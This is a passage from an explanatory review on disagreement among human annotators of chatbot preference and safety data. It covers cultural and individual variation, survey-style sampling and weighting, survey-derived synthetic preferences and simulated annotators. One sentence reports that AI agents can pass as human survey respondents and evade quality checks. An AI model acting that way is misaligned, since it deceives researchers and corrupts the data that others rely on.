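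*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that annotators can be stable in this way. The researchers used two datasets in which the same four people had labelled hundreds of pairs of sentences and explained each label. In one of them, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers, removed the part that reflected the sentences, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when given a single explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50.

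Averaging more of an annotator's explanations made the annotator easier to identify, which would not happen if the explanations were random noise. The classifier relied partly on writing style, such as a liking for long sentences, but annotators remained almost perfectly identifiable after the researchers removed the measured features of style. Some annotators habitually looked for missing evidence, for instance, while others were satisfied by a general similarity. These were English-language tasks with only four annotators each, so the result may not carry over to moral or religious judgements. A consistent annotator can also be wrong, because someone who misunderstands the instructions may misunderstand them every time.

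### A working procedure

Developers can combine these checks when they collect preference data. For the first check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. Repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

The recommended 15–20 repeats per annotator are too few to judge an individual with a weak preference. Someone who prefers an answer 75% of the time will repeat their choice 62.5% of the time, and someone who guesses will do so 50% of the time. Over 20 repeats, the first person would match their earlier choice 12 or 13 times on average and the second 10 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. It is safer to pool the repeats across annotators and use them to find the kinds of items that produce unstable answers.

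Developers should also vary the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the layout of the screen. Different annotators can see different versions, so this needs few extra judgements, but a second person should check that the wordings are equivalent. The form should allow "no preference" and "can't judge". Scheduling each batch within a few days and watching for long runs of identical labels would help catch the problems in the Setswana study.

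The third step is to collect annotators' reasons for their judgments, at least for contested items, and to interview a few annotators about how they understand words such as "helpful". The developer can then decide what to model.

| What the checks find | What to do |
|---|---|
| Ratings of trivial material change at random | Drop the items and keep the annotators |
| Choices change with the order, wording or screen | Revise the question, or average over several versions |
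| Choices are stable, but the reasons reveal a missed fact or instruction | Correct the error, with an expert if necessary, and use one label |
| Choices are stable and the reasons appeal to different standards | Keep the individual labels and model the disagreement |

Many cases will remain unclear. Before excluding any annotators, developers should compare their opinions with those of the annotators they would keep, using items that both groups answer consistently. Suppose the annotators who fail a consistency check choose the religious reply to the grieving user more often than the others do, and choose it again whenever the item reappears. Removing them would make the chatbot more secular, so the developer should train the reward model both with and without them and publish the difference.

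## How much of the disagreement is cultural?

Annotators from different countries may still disagree after a developer has corrected the slips and screen effects. Culture is an obvious explanation, but these annotators often differ in age and ethnicity too, and people from the same country also disagree with each other. To find out how much culture contributes, researchers have to estimate the effects of culture, age, ethnicity and individual differences together.

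Saakyan and colleagues did this for the eight safety datasets they found that record both demographics and geography. Four of them are PRISM, DICES-990, D3CODE and CREHate. Of the other four, DIVE and CulturalFrames contain AI-generated images, and NLPositionality covers hate speech. For Severity, annotators rated how upsetting they found various kinds of harmful content.

### The multilevel model

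The researchers used each annotator's country to place them in one of the cultural zones of the Inglehart-Welzel map. A zone is a group of countries with similar values and histories, and it need not follow geography (the Philippines is in the Latin America zone). The rating that annotator i gives item j is then

rating(i, j) = average + zone(i) + demographics(i) + u(i) + v(j) + error

Here zone(i) is an amount shared by everyone in annotator i's zone, and demographics(i) is the combined effect of the annotator's age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. As before, v(j) is how high item j tends to be rated, but u(i) now measures only how far annotator i's ratings depart from those of others with the same zone and demographics. For yes-or-no labels, a similar formula predicts the odds that the annotator chooses "unsafe".

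Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without the zones. They tested whether adding zones improved the fit by more than chance would, and measured how much it reduced the variance of u(i). That variance would fall by 100% if zones explained every remaining difference between annotators.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Clear improvement from zones? | Change in variance between annotators |
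|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | Yes | −18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | Yes | −6.5% |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | Yes | −4.8% |
| Severity | How upsetting harmful content is | Yes | −3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | No | −2.1% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | Yes | −1.1% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot answers | Yes | −1.1% |
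| DIVE | Safety of generated images | No | +0.3% |

Zones improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, but reduced the unexplained variance between annotators by only 4.6% on average. Without CulturalFrames, the average would be 2.7%. Because CulturalFrames has a nested design, some of the reduction attributed to its zones may come from differences between the images.

The two failures have plausible explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of the annotators came from a single zone, which left little to compare. In DIVE, zones improved the fit only when the model excluded demographics, probably because ethnicity and country of birth overlap. D3CODE, by contrast, doesn't record ethnicity, so some of the differences attributed to its zones may be due to ethnicity.

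Demographics explain about as little of the disagreement as culture does. On average, adding only demographics to a model with neither reduced the variance between annotators by 5.3%, and adding only cultural zones reduced it by 5.1%.

### How an effect can be clear and still small

Annotators for D3CODE rated comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). After adjusting for age and gender, Saakyan and colleagues found that annotators in the African-Islamic zone rated comments 0.30 points higher, on average, than annotators in the English-speaking zone did. The 95% confidence interval is 0.24 to 0.36, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

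But annotators within a zone differ much more than that. The annotator effect has a variance of 0.41, or a standard deviation of 0.64 points. If we pick one person at random from each of these two zones, there is only a 63% chance that the one from the African-Islamic zone tends to give higher ratings, compared with 50% if the zones did not differ.

The difference between the zones is easier to detect with more annotators. With 20 people per zone, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.2, so a gap of 0.30 could easily be due to chance. With 500, the standard error would be about 0.04, and the same gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The distributions for the two zones would overlap just as much in both cases.

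Culture can also change what a demographic trait predicts. In D3CODE, women rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did in the English-speaking zone, but 0.28 points less offensive in the Confucian zone. Reserving a jury seat for a woman could therefore make a verdict harsher or more lenient, depending on where she lives. Saakyan and colleagues found no clear evidence of such interactions in the other seven datasets, but D3CODE is the largest of the eight and the only one balanced by age and gender within each zone.

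### Which items divide cultures?

Groups that differ little on average can still disagree strongly about particular comments. To find such cases, Saakyan and colleagues assigned annotators to the four quadrants of the Inglehart-Welzel map, again by country. They call an item culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. A dataset with no annotators from that quadrant would probably list the item as safe.

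A few votes can't establish what most people in a quadrant think, so the method works with probabilities. Let θ be the share of people in a quadrant who would call the item unsafe. Before any votes, the method treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If k of n annotators then call the item unsafe, θ follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the probability that a majority of quadrant q would call it unsafe is

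H(q) = P(θ > 0.5)

The sensitivity score for quadrant q is the probability that its majority would call the item unsafe while the majority in every other quadrant would not:

S(q) = H(q) × the product of 1 − H(r) over the other quadrants r

An item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant. A quadrant is included in the calculation only if it has at least three votes on the item and its voters don't all share one gender or age group (or, in some datasets, one ethnicity).

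One commenter in D3CODE expresses disgust with the Roman Catholic Church and asks how many more decades it will take to "wise up". All five annotators from the traditional and self-expression quadrant considered the comment unsafe, but none of the eight from the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant did. H is therefore 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 0.98, for the traditional quadrant and (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002, for the secular-rational one. If only these two quadrants are included, S for the traditional quadrant is 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

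The rate of culturally sensitive items was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate, 10.9% in D3CODE and 3.0% in Severity, which has only 66 items. The average across these five datasets and NLPositionality, which has just nine usable items, was 10.5%. Raising the threshold for S from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the average to 3.4%, and raising it to 0.9 reduced the average to 0.4%.

Saakyan and colleagues conclude that poor geographic coverage could cause developers to miss roughly 10% of unsafe items, but that figure is a share of all items with enough votes, both safe and unsafe. It also adds up the items that only one quadrant considered unsafe, across all the quadrants, so leaving out any one quadrant would miss only some of them. In D3CODE, leaving out the traditional and survival quadrant would affect 289 of 4,453 comments (6.5%), while leaving out the secular-rational and survival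 quadrant would affect 12.

Chance could also produce many of these comments. Suppose 30% of people in every quadrant would call a comment unsafe, so there is no cultural difference. With eight annotators from each of two quadrants, the method would still flag the comment 9% of the time. If opinion were evenly split in every quadrant, it would flag the comment 26% of the time. It would rarely flag comments that almost everyone judges alike, so the overall rate of false alarms depends on the mix of comments. Researchers could estimate that rate by shuffling the annotators' quadrants at random and counting the flagged comments again, much as Lee and colleagues did with random panels for CREHate. Without that comparison, the 10% is weak evidence about how many comments cultures actually disagree on.

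Some real differences may have little to do with an item's content. In DIVE, DICES-990 and D3CODE, the traditional and survival quadrant alone accounted for 60–82% of the flagged items. In D3CODE, that quadrant's annotators gave higher ratings in general, and any rating above 0 counted as "unsafe". A general tendency to rate higher would therefore make many borderline comments count as unsafe, whether it came from stricter standards or from different habits in using a scale.

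Recruiting more widely doesn't solve the problem if the developer pools the votes. Eight of the 13 annotators called the comment about the Church safe, so a majority vote would label it safe even with the second quadrant represented. But letting any one quadrant declare an item unsafe would be excessive, because ordinary criticism of a church would then be treated as harmful everywhere. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship and needless refusals. They suggest instead adapting a model to the place where people use it.

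### Moral values or country?

Since country predicts so little, a person's moral values might predict their ratings better. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the ratings and moral questionnaires that became D3CODE. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Country and region together made up about 8% of the variation between people. Even so, ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Giving annotators a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences only somewhat.

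Not all of the 39.5% reflects moral values. It includes anything that makes one person consistently rate higher than another, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. To see what values contribute, Davani and colleagues split each annotator's questionnaire score into two parts:

care(i) = average care score in i's country + i's deviation from that average

Care is concern about physical and emotional harm to others, scored from 1 to 5. Annotators who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, a concern about bodily and spiritual contamination, the increase was 0.05 points. Both results were statistically significant. A country's average score on either value had no significant effect.

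This supports asking people about their values, but national averages may still matter. For care, the estimated effect of the country average was 0.27, nearly twice the individual effect. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), partly because the estimate is based on 21 countries, while the individual effect is based on more than 4,000 people.

The individual effect is also modest. Two people from the same country whose care scores differ by two points would differ by 0.28 points in their ratings, about as much as the average gap between the African-Islamic and English-speaking zones. This may be an overestimate, because someone who favours high numbers would tend to give them both on the questionnaire and when rating comments. The questionnaire also came after the comments, so reading them could have affected how much annotators said they cared about harm.

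When a study covers only 21 countries, one of them can change its conclusions. Davani and colleagues checked whether annotators in countries culturally closer to the United States found comments less offensive. The relationship was significant without China (p = 0.005) but not with it (p = 0.18). China's annotators gave the lowest offensiveness ratings, averaging below 0.6. But more than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50, an age group that made up less than half of the annotators in every other country, so the low ratings may partly reflect who took part.

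### Disagreement within countries and communities

Differences between countries may be even smaller for everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within each of the five countries they surveyed, but the two Inglehart-Welzel axes did not account for significant variation between countries. The prompts covered topics such as travel, productivity and wedding toasts. People who disagree about insults to a church may well want similar packing lists, so this result is compatible with the regional differences in D3CODE.

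The finding about differences between countries is more reliable than the one about differences within them. Only about 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two axes, or seven per axis if they were evenly divided. Americans picked the default reply 61% of the time, so if those picks are excluded, a typical American's position on an axis may rest on about three choices. With so few choices, chance alone would spread out the positions of people within a country. Chance has little effect on the national averages, which are based on 3,000 people each.

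We might expect people who share an identity narrower than nationality to agree more. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs against LGBTQIA+ people, Black people and women that some members of each group have reclaimed, using them among themselves to express solidarity or pride. The researchers collected 100 posts per word and recruited 21 annotators, each from the group targeted by the word they judged. Annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

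Agreement was low for all three words. When annotators assumed the author was a member, agreement beyond chance was between 0.17 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect. When they assumed the author was an outsider, it was about 0.25 for two of the words and −0.06 for the slur against Black people. A figure near zero can occur even when people mostly agree, because if nearly everyone wants to report nearly every post, a few exceptions are enough to produce it. In interviews, seven annotators described how their upbringing and personal history with a word had shaped their judgements.

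This is good evidence that a developer can't learn a community's view of a slur by asking one or two of its members. But Chance and colleagues had no annotators from outside the groups, so the study can't show whether members agree with one another more than outsiders would. It also can't establish how opinion divides in any of these communities, because each word had only six to nine annotators, all recruited through networks for AI researchers.

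Some of the disagreement came from missing context rather than different attitudes. Annotators saw only the text of each post, and one read a post as a reference to the singer Beyoncé while another thought it was nonsense. The author's identity also mattered, but Perspective API, an automated tool that scores posts for abuse, can't take it into account. For posts with the slur against Black people, its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. More annotators would not have fixed that error unless the tool also had information about the author.

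### Is country a fair stand-in for culture?

Saakyan and colleagues and Davani and colleagues both measure culture through geography, and the choice of measure affects the results. In DIVE, without demographics in the model, zones clearly predicted ratings when Saakyan and colleagues assigned them by country of birth (p = 0.003), but not when they used nationality (p = 0.34). DICES-990 has annotators from only the United States and India, so any other difference between the two pools, including how they were recruited, would count as culture.

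It is also unclear whether zones predict ratings because they capture values. In PRISM, an annotator's zone predicted their safety ratings, but their country's scores on the two value axes did not. Zones also reflect religion, history and economic circumstances, any of which might affect ratings. The PRISM analysis left out annotators born in Afghanistan, Cuba, Jamaica and several other countries that had no zone on the map.

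A second criticism is that the approach encourages essentialism, the belief that a culture has a fixed character that all its members share. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the map may reflect this belief and stigmatise developing countries. Their quadrants are especially crude, since one can contain both Confucian and Orthodox European countries. They also assign people to a quadrant by their country's average, although Zhang and colleagues found people in every quadrant in all five countries they surveyed. The five annotators who objected to the comment about the Church lived in countries with traditional values on average, but may not have held those values themselves.

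The ecological fallacy includes treating a group average as a fact about each member, and also assuming that a relationship between group averages holds among individuals. Davani and colleagues found that people in regions with higher average care scores tended to find comments more offensive, and within most regions, individuals with higher care scores did too. In the region that includes China, however, individuals with higher care scores found comments slightly less offensive, so a developer who applied the regional pattern to them would get the direction wrong.

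Saakyan and colleagues defend country as a pragmatic starting point, which is reasonable for recruitment. Country is easy to record, and recruiting from many countries makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem everyone else has missed. Using country to predict what a particular person wants is much harder to justify. If the grieving user writes from Brazil, for example, the national average is a poor reason to choose the religious reply.

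Developers who recruit by country could also ask annotators a few questions about their values and religion, then test whether country still predicts ratings after controlling for the answers. If it does, they should check for other causes, such as local law, a word whose meaning differs between countries, or differences in how people use the rating scale, before attributing the remaining difference to culture.

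## Who gets asked, and can weighting or simulated annotators fill the gaps?

Suppose a developer recruits annotators in Brazil who all read English and do paid tasks online. They may judge the two replies to the grieving user differently from Brazilians who have never done such tasks. Better questions won't reveal the difference, because those other Brazilians are not in the data.

Survey researchers face the same problem, and they have a framework for it called total survey error. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, trace it to the gap between the conditions under which a random sample gives unbiased estimates and what surveys manage in practice. *The total survey error framework*, from the book *Bit by Bit*, divides the total into two parts:

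total survey error = representation errors + measurement errors

Representation errors concern who answers, while measurement errors occur when the answers don't capture what the researcher wanted to know, for example because of faulty translations or different habits in using rating scales. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies the idea of measurement error to annotation by splitting the variation in labels into a part due to the item, a part due to the annotator and a remainder.

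### Who ends up in the data

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, point out that an annotation task looks much like a web survey. But a survey estimates what share of a population holds each opinion, while a model learns patterns across many items. Individual items therefore don't need representative panels, as long as the dataset as a whole represents the population's views. Soft labels are an exception if developers want them to show how a population divides on a particular item.

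When a developer wants preference data for Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, the target population is everyone whose views the data should represent. That could mean people who use the developer's chatbot or people affected by its answers, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter leave the choice open. If Zimbabwean users are younger than other Zimbabweans, the developer would need different annotators under each definition.

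The University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys list four kinds of representation error. Coverage error arises when the developer cannot reach part of the target population, such as people who aren't on the recruitment platform. Sampling error arises because the developer asks only some of the people within reach. Nonresponse error arises when those who decline or drop out differ from those who take part. Adjustment error comes from imperfect attempts to correct the other three.

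In annotation, unequal participation adds to the problem of nonresponse. A survey has a fixed number of questions, but annotators often continue until they choose to stop. A few people can therefore supply most of the judgements, even if the list of annotators looks balanced.

Existing datasets have large gaps. PRISM's annotators were English-speaking workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that more than 40% of them came from the United States and Britain. This was partly because Prolific could match samples to the census only in those two countries, and each matched sample needed at least 300 people. For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues set up 33 national studies with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places. Agarwal and colleagues wanted evaluators from five countries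 to test their own models, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there.

The imbalance doesn't always favour rich countries. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose annotators were 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Such a dataset could represent neither the model's users nor the world's population, and a developer who assumed its bias was Western would correct it in the wrong direction.

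Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate letting a panel choose a language model for everyone. They drew random panels of participants, had each panel pick its highest-rated model, and measured how much other participants liked that model. In the US sample, the population as a whole liked the models chosen by panels of 100 White people at least as much as those chosen by representative panels of the same size, but non-White participants liked them less. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have missed this harm to non-White participants.

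### How selection becomes bias

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter explain that bias arises when the people more likely to take part are also more likely to give a particular label, so an unbalanced pool of annotators doesn't necessarily produce biased data. Their example is a cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes, who may be keener than others to label pictures of possible violations and quicker to see a violation in them.

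For a simple share, the size of the bias is

bias = Cov(p, y) / average p

where p is a person's chance of taking part, y is 1 if they would choose the religious reply and 0 otherwise, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together.

Suppose that half of a population is religious and half is secular. If 80% of the religious half and 20% of the secular half would choose the religious reply, then 50% of the whole population would choose it. But religious people have a 1% chance of joining the annotation project, while secular people have a 9% chance. The covariance between the chance of joining and preferring the religious reply is −0.012. Dividing it by the average chance of joining, 0.05, gives a bias of −0.24, so the project would estimate that only 26% of people prefer the religious reply. Recruiting ten times as many annotators in the same way would make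 the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

### Quotas and probability samples

In a probability sample, researchers invite people at random, and everyone in the target population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The European Social Survey uses this method. The Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart, has nationally representative samples, typically of at least 1,200 people per country. Trained interviewers question participants face to face in widely spoken languages.

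A quota sample instead fixes the number of people from each group. A recruiter may reserve half the places for women and then accept the first women who volunteer. The sample will have the right share of women, but they may differ from the women who never saw the invitation. The quotas in PRISM ensured that each region was included, but did not make the participants typical of their regions. Even the two samples matched to the census were somewhat skewed, and Kirk and colleagues could only partly correct the skew.

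Probability samples have gaps too, because many of the people selected refuse to take part. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, notes that response rates in cross-national surveys are falling. Wang also notes that AI agents can now pass as human respondents and evade standard quality checks, which is presumably a bigger problem for online panels than for face-to-face interviews.

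Eckman, Plank and Kreuter doubt that random recruitment would work for annotation, since many people have no interest in labelling data. They also consider training annotators to judge alike, which would reduce the bias by removing the variation perspectivists want to keep. Their third option is to accept an unbalanced pool and weight it.

### Weighting

Post-stratification is the simplest form of weighting. It divides people into groups and gives everyone in a group the weight

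w = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

With the chances of joining above, religious people make up 50% of the population but only 10% of the annotators. Each religious annotator therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. For 1,000 annotators, the figures are:

| Group | Annotators | Weight | Choose the religious reply | Weighted choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 100 | 5 | 80 | 400 |
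| Secular | 900 | 0.56 | 180 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 260 | 500 |

The weights add up to 1,000, so the weighted share is 50%, which is correct. A developer can use the same weights to train a reward model by multiplying the loss for each comparison by the annotator's weight. Without weights, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model would score the secular reply about 1.05 points above the religious one. Weighting would make the two scores equal, but the model would still give each reply only a single score.

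Weighting also makes estimates less precise. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

which here comes to 360. The developer has paid 1,000 annotators and gets the precision of 360, because half the result now depends on 100 people. That is a good trade when it removes a bias of 24 percentage points.

Weighting can make an estimate less accurate when the groups hardly differ. If 52% of religious people and 48% of secular people would choose the religious reply, the unweighted estimate has a bias of only 1.6 points. Its typical error from bias and chance combined is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 points for the weighted estimate. Such small differences may be common, because single demographic traits usually explain little of the disagreement between annotators. Developers should therefore weight by traits that predict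 the judgement in question, and check that weighting changes the result before accepting the loss of precision.

The more serious limitation is that weighting treats the people in the sample as typical of their group. Suppose only 60% of the religious people on the platform would choose the religious reply, because those who read English and work online are less devout than the rest. The weighted share would then be 40% instead of 50%, and the data would not reveal the error. Weighting also cannot represent a group that has no annotators. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter add that some online workers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy, which would put the weights on the wrong people.

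### Copying the missing annotators' judgements

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether weighting helps a trained model. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each judgement that many times in the training data. In the example above, multiplying the weights by 1.8 gives 9 for religious annotators and 1 for secular ones, so each religious annotator's judgement appears nine times.

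The experiment used 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' study of screen designs. Eckman and colleagues imagined a population with equal numbers of lenient and strict people. For each tweet, they took the share of real annotators who had called it offensive, then lowered that share for the lenient type and raised it by the same amount for the strict type. The shift ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. They used these adjusted shares to generate simulated judgements.

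A representative training set had six judgements per tweet from each of two annotator types, lenient and strict. An unbalanced set had six from the lenient type and three from the strict type. Dividing each type's share of the representative set by its share of the unbalanced set gives weights of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for lenient judgements and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for strict ones, which become 1 and 2 when multiplied by 4/3. PAIR restored the balance by copying each strict judgement once.

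Eckman and colleagues trained a text classifier on each set and measured how far its predicted probability of "offensive" was from the share of annotators who had chosen that label. Training on unbalanced data increased this error, more so as the two types differed more. After PAIR, the error was close to that of the classifier trained on representative data. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions barely differed between the training sets, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the error in the probabilities. That error matters to a platform that uses the probabilities to send borderline comments to a human reviewer.

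For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, PAIR brought no improvement on the test tweets as a whole. It showed signs of improvement on tweets that 40–60% of annotators had labelled as hate speech, where the choice of annotators matters most.

These results show that replication can work when its assumptions hold. In the simulation, the two types were the only source of systematic difference between annotators, the researchers knew everyone's type, and the strict annotators in the sample were just like the ones left out. Real projects can't guarantee any of these conditions. Copying a judgement also adds no information about the group, so a model trained on 100 people's choices, each repeated nine times, may learn the quirks of those 100 people.

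In a 2025 talk, *High Quality Training Data for AI Models*, Eckman listed two questions that still need research: which population to weight to, and how best to use weights in training. The first is partly political, because weighting a global chatbot's annotators by world population would give India and China the most influence, while weighting by current users would favour the places where the product already sells.

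### Turning survey answers into preferences

If developers can't recruit annotators in Zimbabwe, they might use what Zimbabweans have already told survey interviewers. PLURAL, released in July 2026, takes this approach using the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups. They kept the 41 groups about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing, such as which qualities children should learn. They dropped questions about personal habits and about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. Then they selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

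For each respondent and question group, a language model received the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. It wrote five requests for advice that this person might send a chatbot, each with one short reply that fitted the person's answers and one that took a contrasting position. A second prompt expanded both replies into the style of a chatbot. The researchers chose at random among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 to limit the influence of any one model's tendencies. All the text is in English. The paper reports about 500,000 preferences, although 2,000 respondents with 41 groups and five requests each would give 410,000.

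The generated replies kept much of the information in the survey. A simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated replies, compared with 20% for guessing. The spread of respondents within each country also stayed similar. But the generating models were given each respondent's demographic profile, so some of the national differences in the text could come from the models' learned associations with those demographics.

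Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can learn from the data by using direct preference optimization to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. Each version answered 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give employees equal bonuses or reward the best performers. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with national scores from GLOBE, an older study of middle managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India), while telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%.

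The survey answers seem to have contributed to this. For India, the researchers also generated preferences from invented personas. Training on these reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number of preferences based on the survey.

Next, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and chose the answer more typical of their country's values. The table shows the estimated probability that they chose the answer from the model trained on PLURAL.

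| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama model | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | – |

Neither result for Brazil was clearly better than chance. The others may overstate the benefit, because the researchers selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most. The evaluators were Prolific workers, mostly young and male. To reduce the effect of this skew, Agarwal and colleagues asked them what was typical of their country instead of what they preferred. But an answer can match people's image of their country without being what they want from a chatbot.

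The trained models also differed from one another much less than the countries they were meant to represent, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept 30%, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the training method.

PLURAL's main weakness is that no respondent saw the chatbot replies. Someone who told an interviewer that God is very important in their life might still want practical advice from a chatbot after a death, and we can't tell from the survey. The dataset has a much better sample of people than PRISM, but it uses a language model's guesses in place of their own judgements of the replies. Researchers could check those guesses by asking some survey respondents to choose between the replies themselves.

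### Can language models stand in for missing annotators?

A cheaper approach is to have a language model simulate annotators. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE by having models predict whether the majority in each quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel map would consider an item unsafe. They trained two fairly small models on some of the items and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as annotators from each quadrant.

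All four models did better on DICES-990 and CREHate than a rule that labels everything unsafe. On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with judgements from all four quadrants, they did not consistently beat that rule. They did worst on the secular-rational/survival and traditional/self-expression quadrants. Some of the errors may come from unreliable labels, since a quadrant's "majority" could rest on as few as three votes. The largest current models might do better.

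In the same study, Saakyan and colleagues trained the two smaller models to separate divisive items, which only one quadrant considered unsafe, from items that every quadrant considered safe. The models had F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.72, compared with 0.67 for labelling every item as divisive. A developer could use such a model to decide which items to send first to annotators in several countries, but would also need to send a random selection because the model's advantage is so small.

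In Wang's study, simulated survey answers seem to draw mainly on the name of the respondent's country. The study gave two language models the profiles of up to 685 real European Social Survey respondents in each of 30 countries and asked the models 42 of the survey's questions. With only a respondent's gender, age and year of birth, the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, while a full profile of 20 characteristics gave 0.44.

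The models could hardly distinguish between people within a country. The typical correlation between a simulated answer and the real person's answer was at most 0.03. A simple statistical model fitted to the survey data reached 0.21 with five demographic traits, so the profiles contained information that the language models did not use. In a repeated run, 95% of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random. A developer who generated 685 Portuguese annotators this way would get something close to a single opinion about Portugal, repeated with random variation.

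Even the language model's estimates of national averages were less accurate than simply averaging the results from a country's neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.180 for the model and 0.056 for the neighbours' average. The comparison somewhat favours the neighbours' average, because those countries had been surveyed with the same questions, but it is the right comparison for a developer who has data from nearby countries and must estimate results for a missing country.

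Wang tested only two models, both from 2024 and with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models may well do better. Wang also cites a study by Park and colleagues in which simulations based on people's own interviews or survey answers matched those people much more closely. The simulations reproduced their answers 82–86% as consistently as the people themselves did two weeks later. This agrees with the evidence that past labels predict an annotator's judgements better than demographics do. But such simulations do little to improve coverage, because the developer must first reach each person to be simulated.

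### Answers that change with the format

A simulated annotator's answers can also depend on details that have nothing to do with culture. In Wang's study, the better model ranked countries roughly backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. For ten of these, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt didn't explain the numbers. When the prompt described both ends of the scale in words, naming the country improved the rankings on most of these questions instead of making them worse.

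Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked the model to write out its answer instead of giving a number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

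A prompt's tone can also affect a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on the Inglehart-Welzel map by asking them ten survey questions. Switching between a neutral, a friendly and a combative prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, but another by only 0.11. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, variation from wording and random sampling exceeded the differences between models. That comparison is less informative than it sounds for anyone simulating a country, because if all the models gave nearly the same answer, even slight noise would exceed the differences between them.

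Prompt wording sometimes has little effect on a model's verdicts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a test in which three language models judged 141 safety items. The prompt's wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in the verdicts, while the choice of model accounted for 43.8%. Another 16.7% came from models differing more on some items than on others. The effect of a prompt probably depends on the task and on what changes, since reversing a scale is a bigger change than rephrasing an instruction. But a developer who replaced human annotators with one of these models would have got verdicts that depended heavily on which one they picked.

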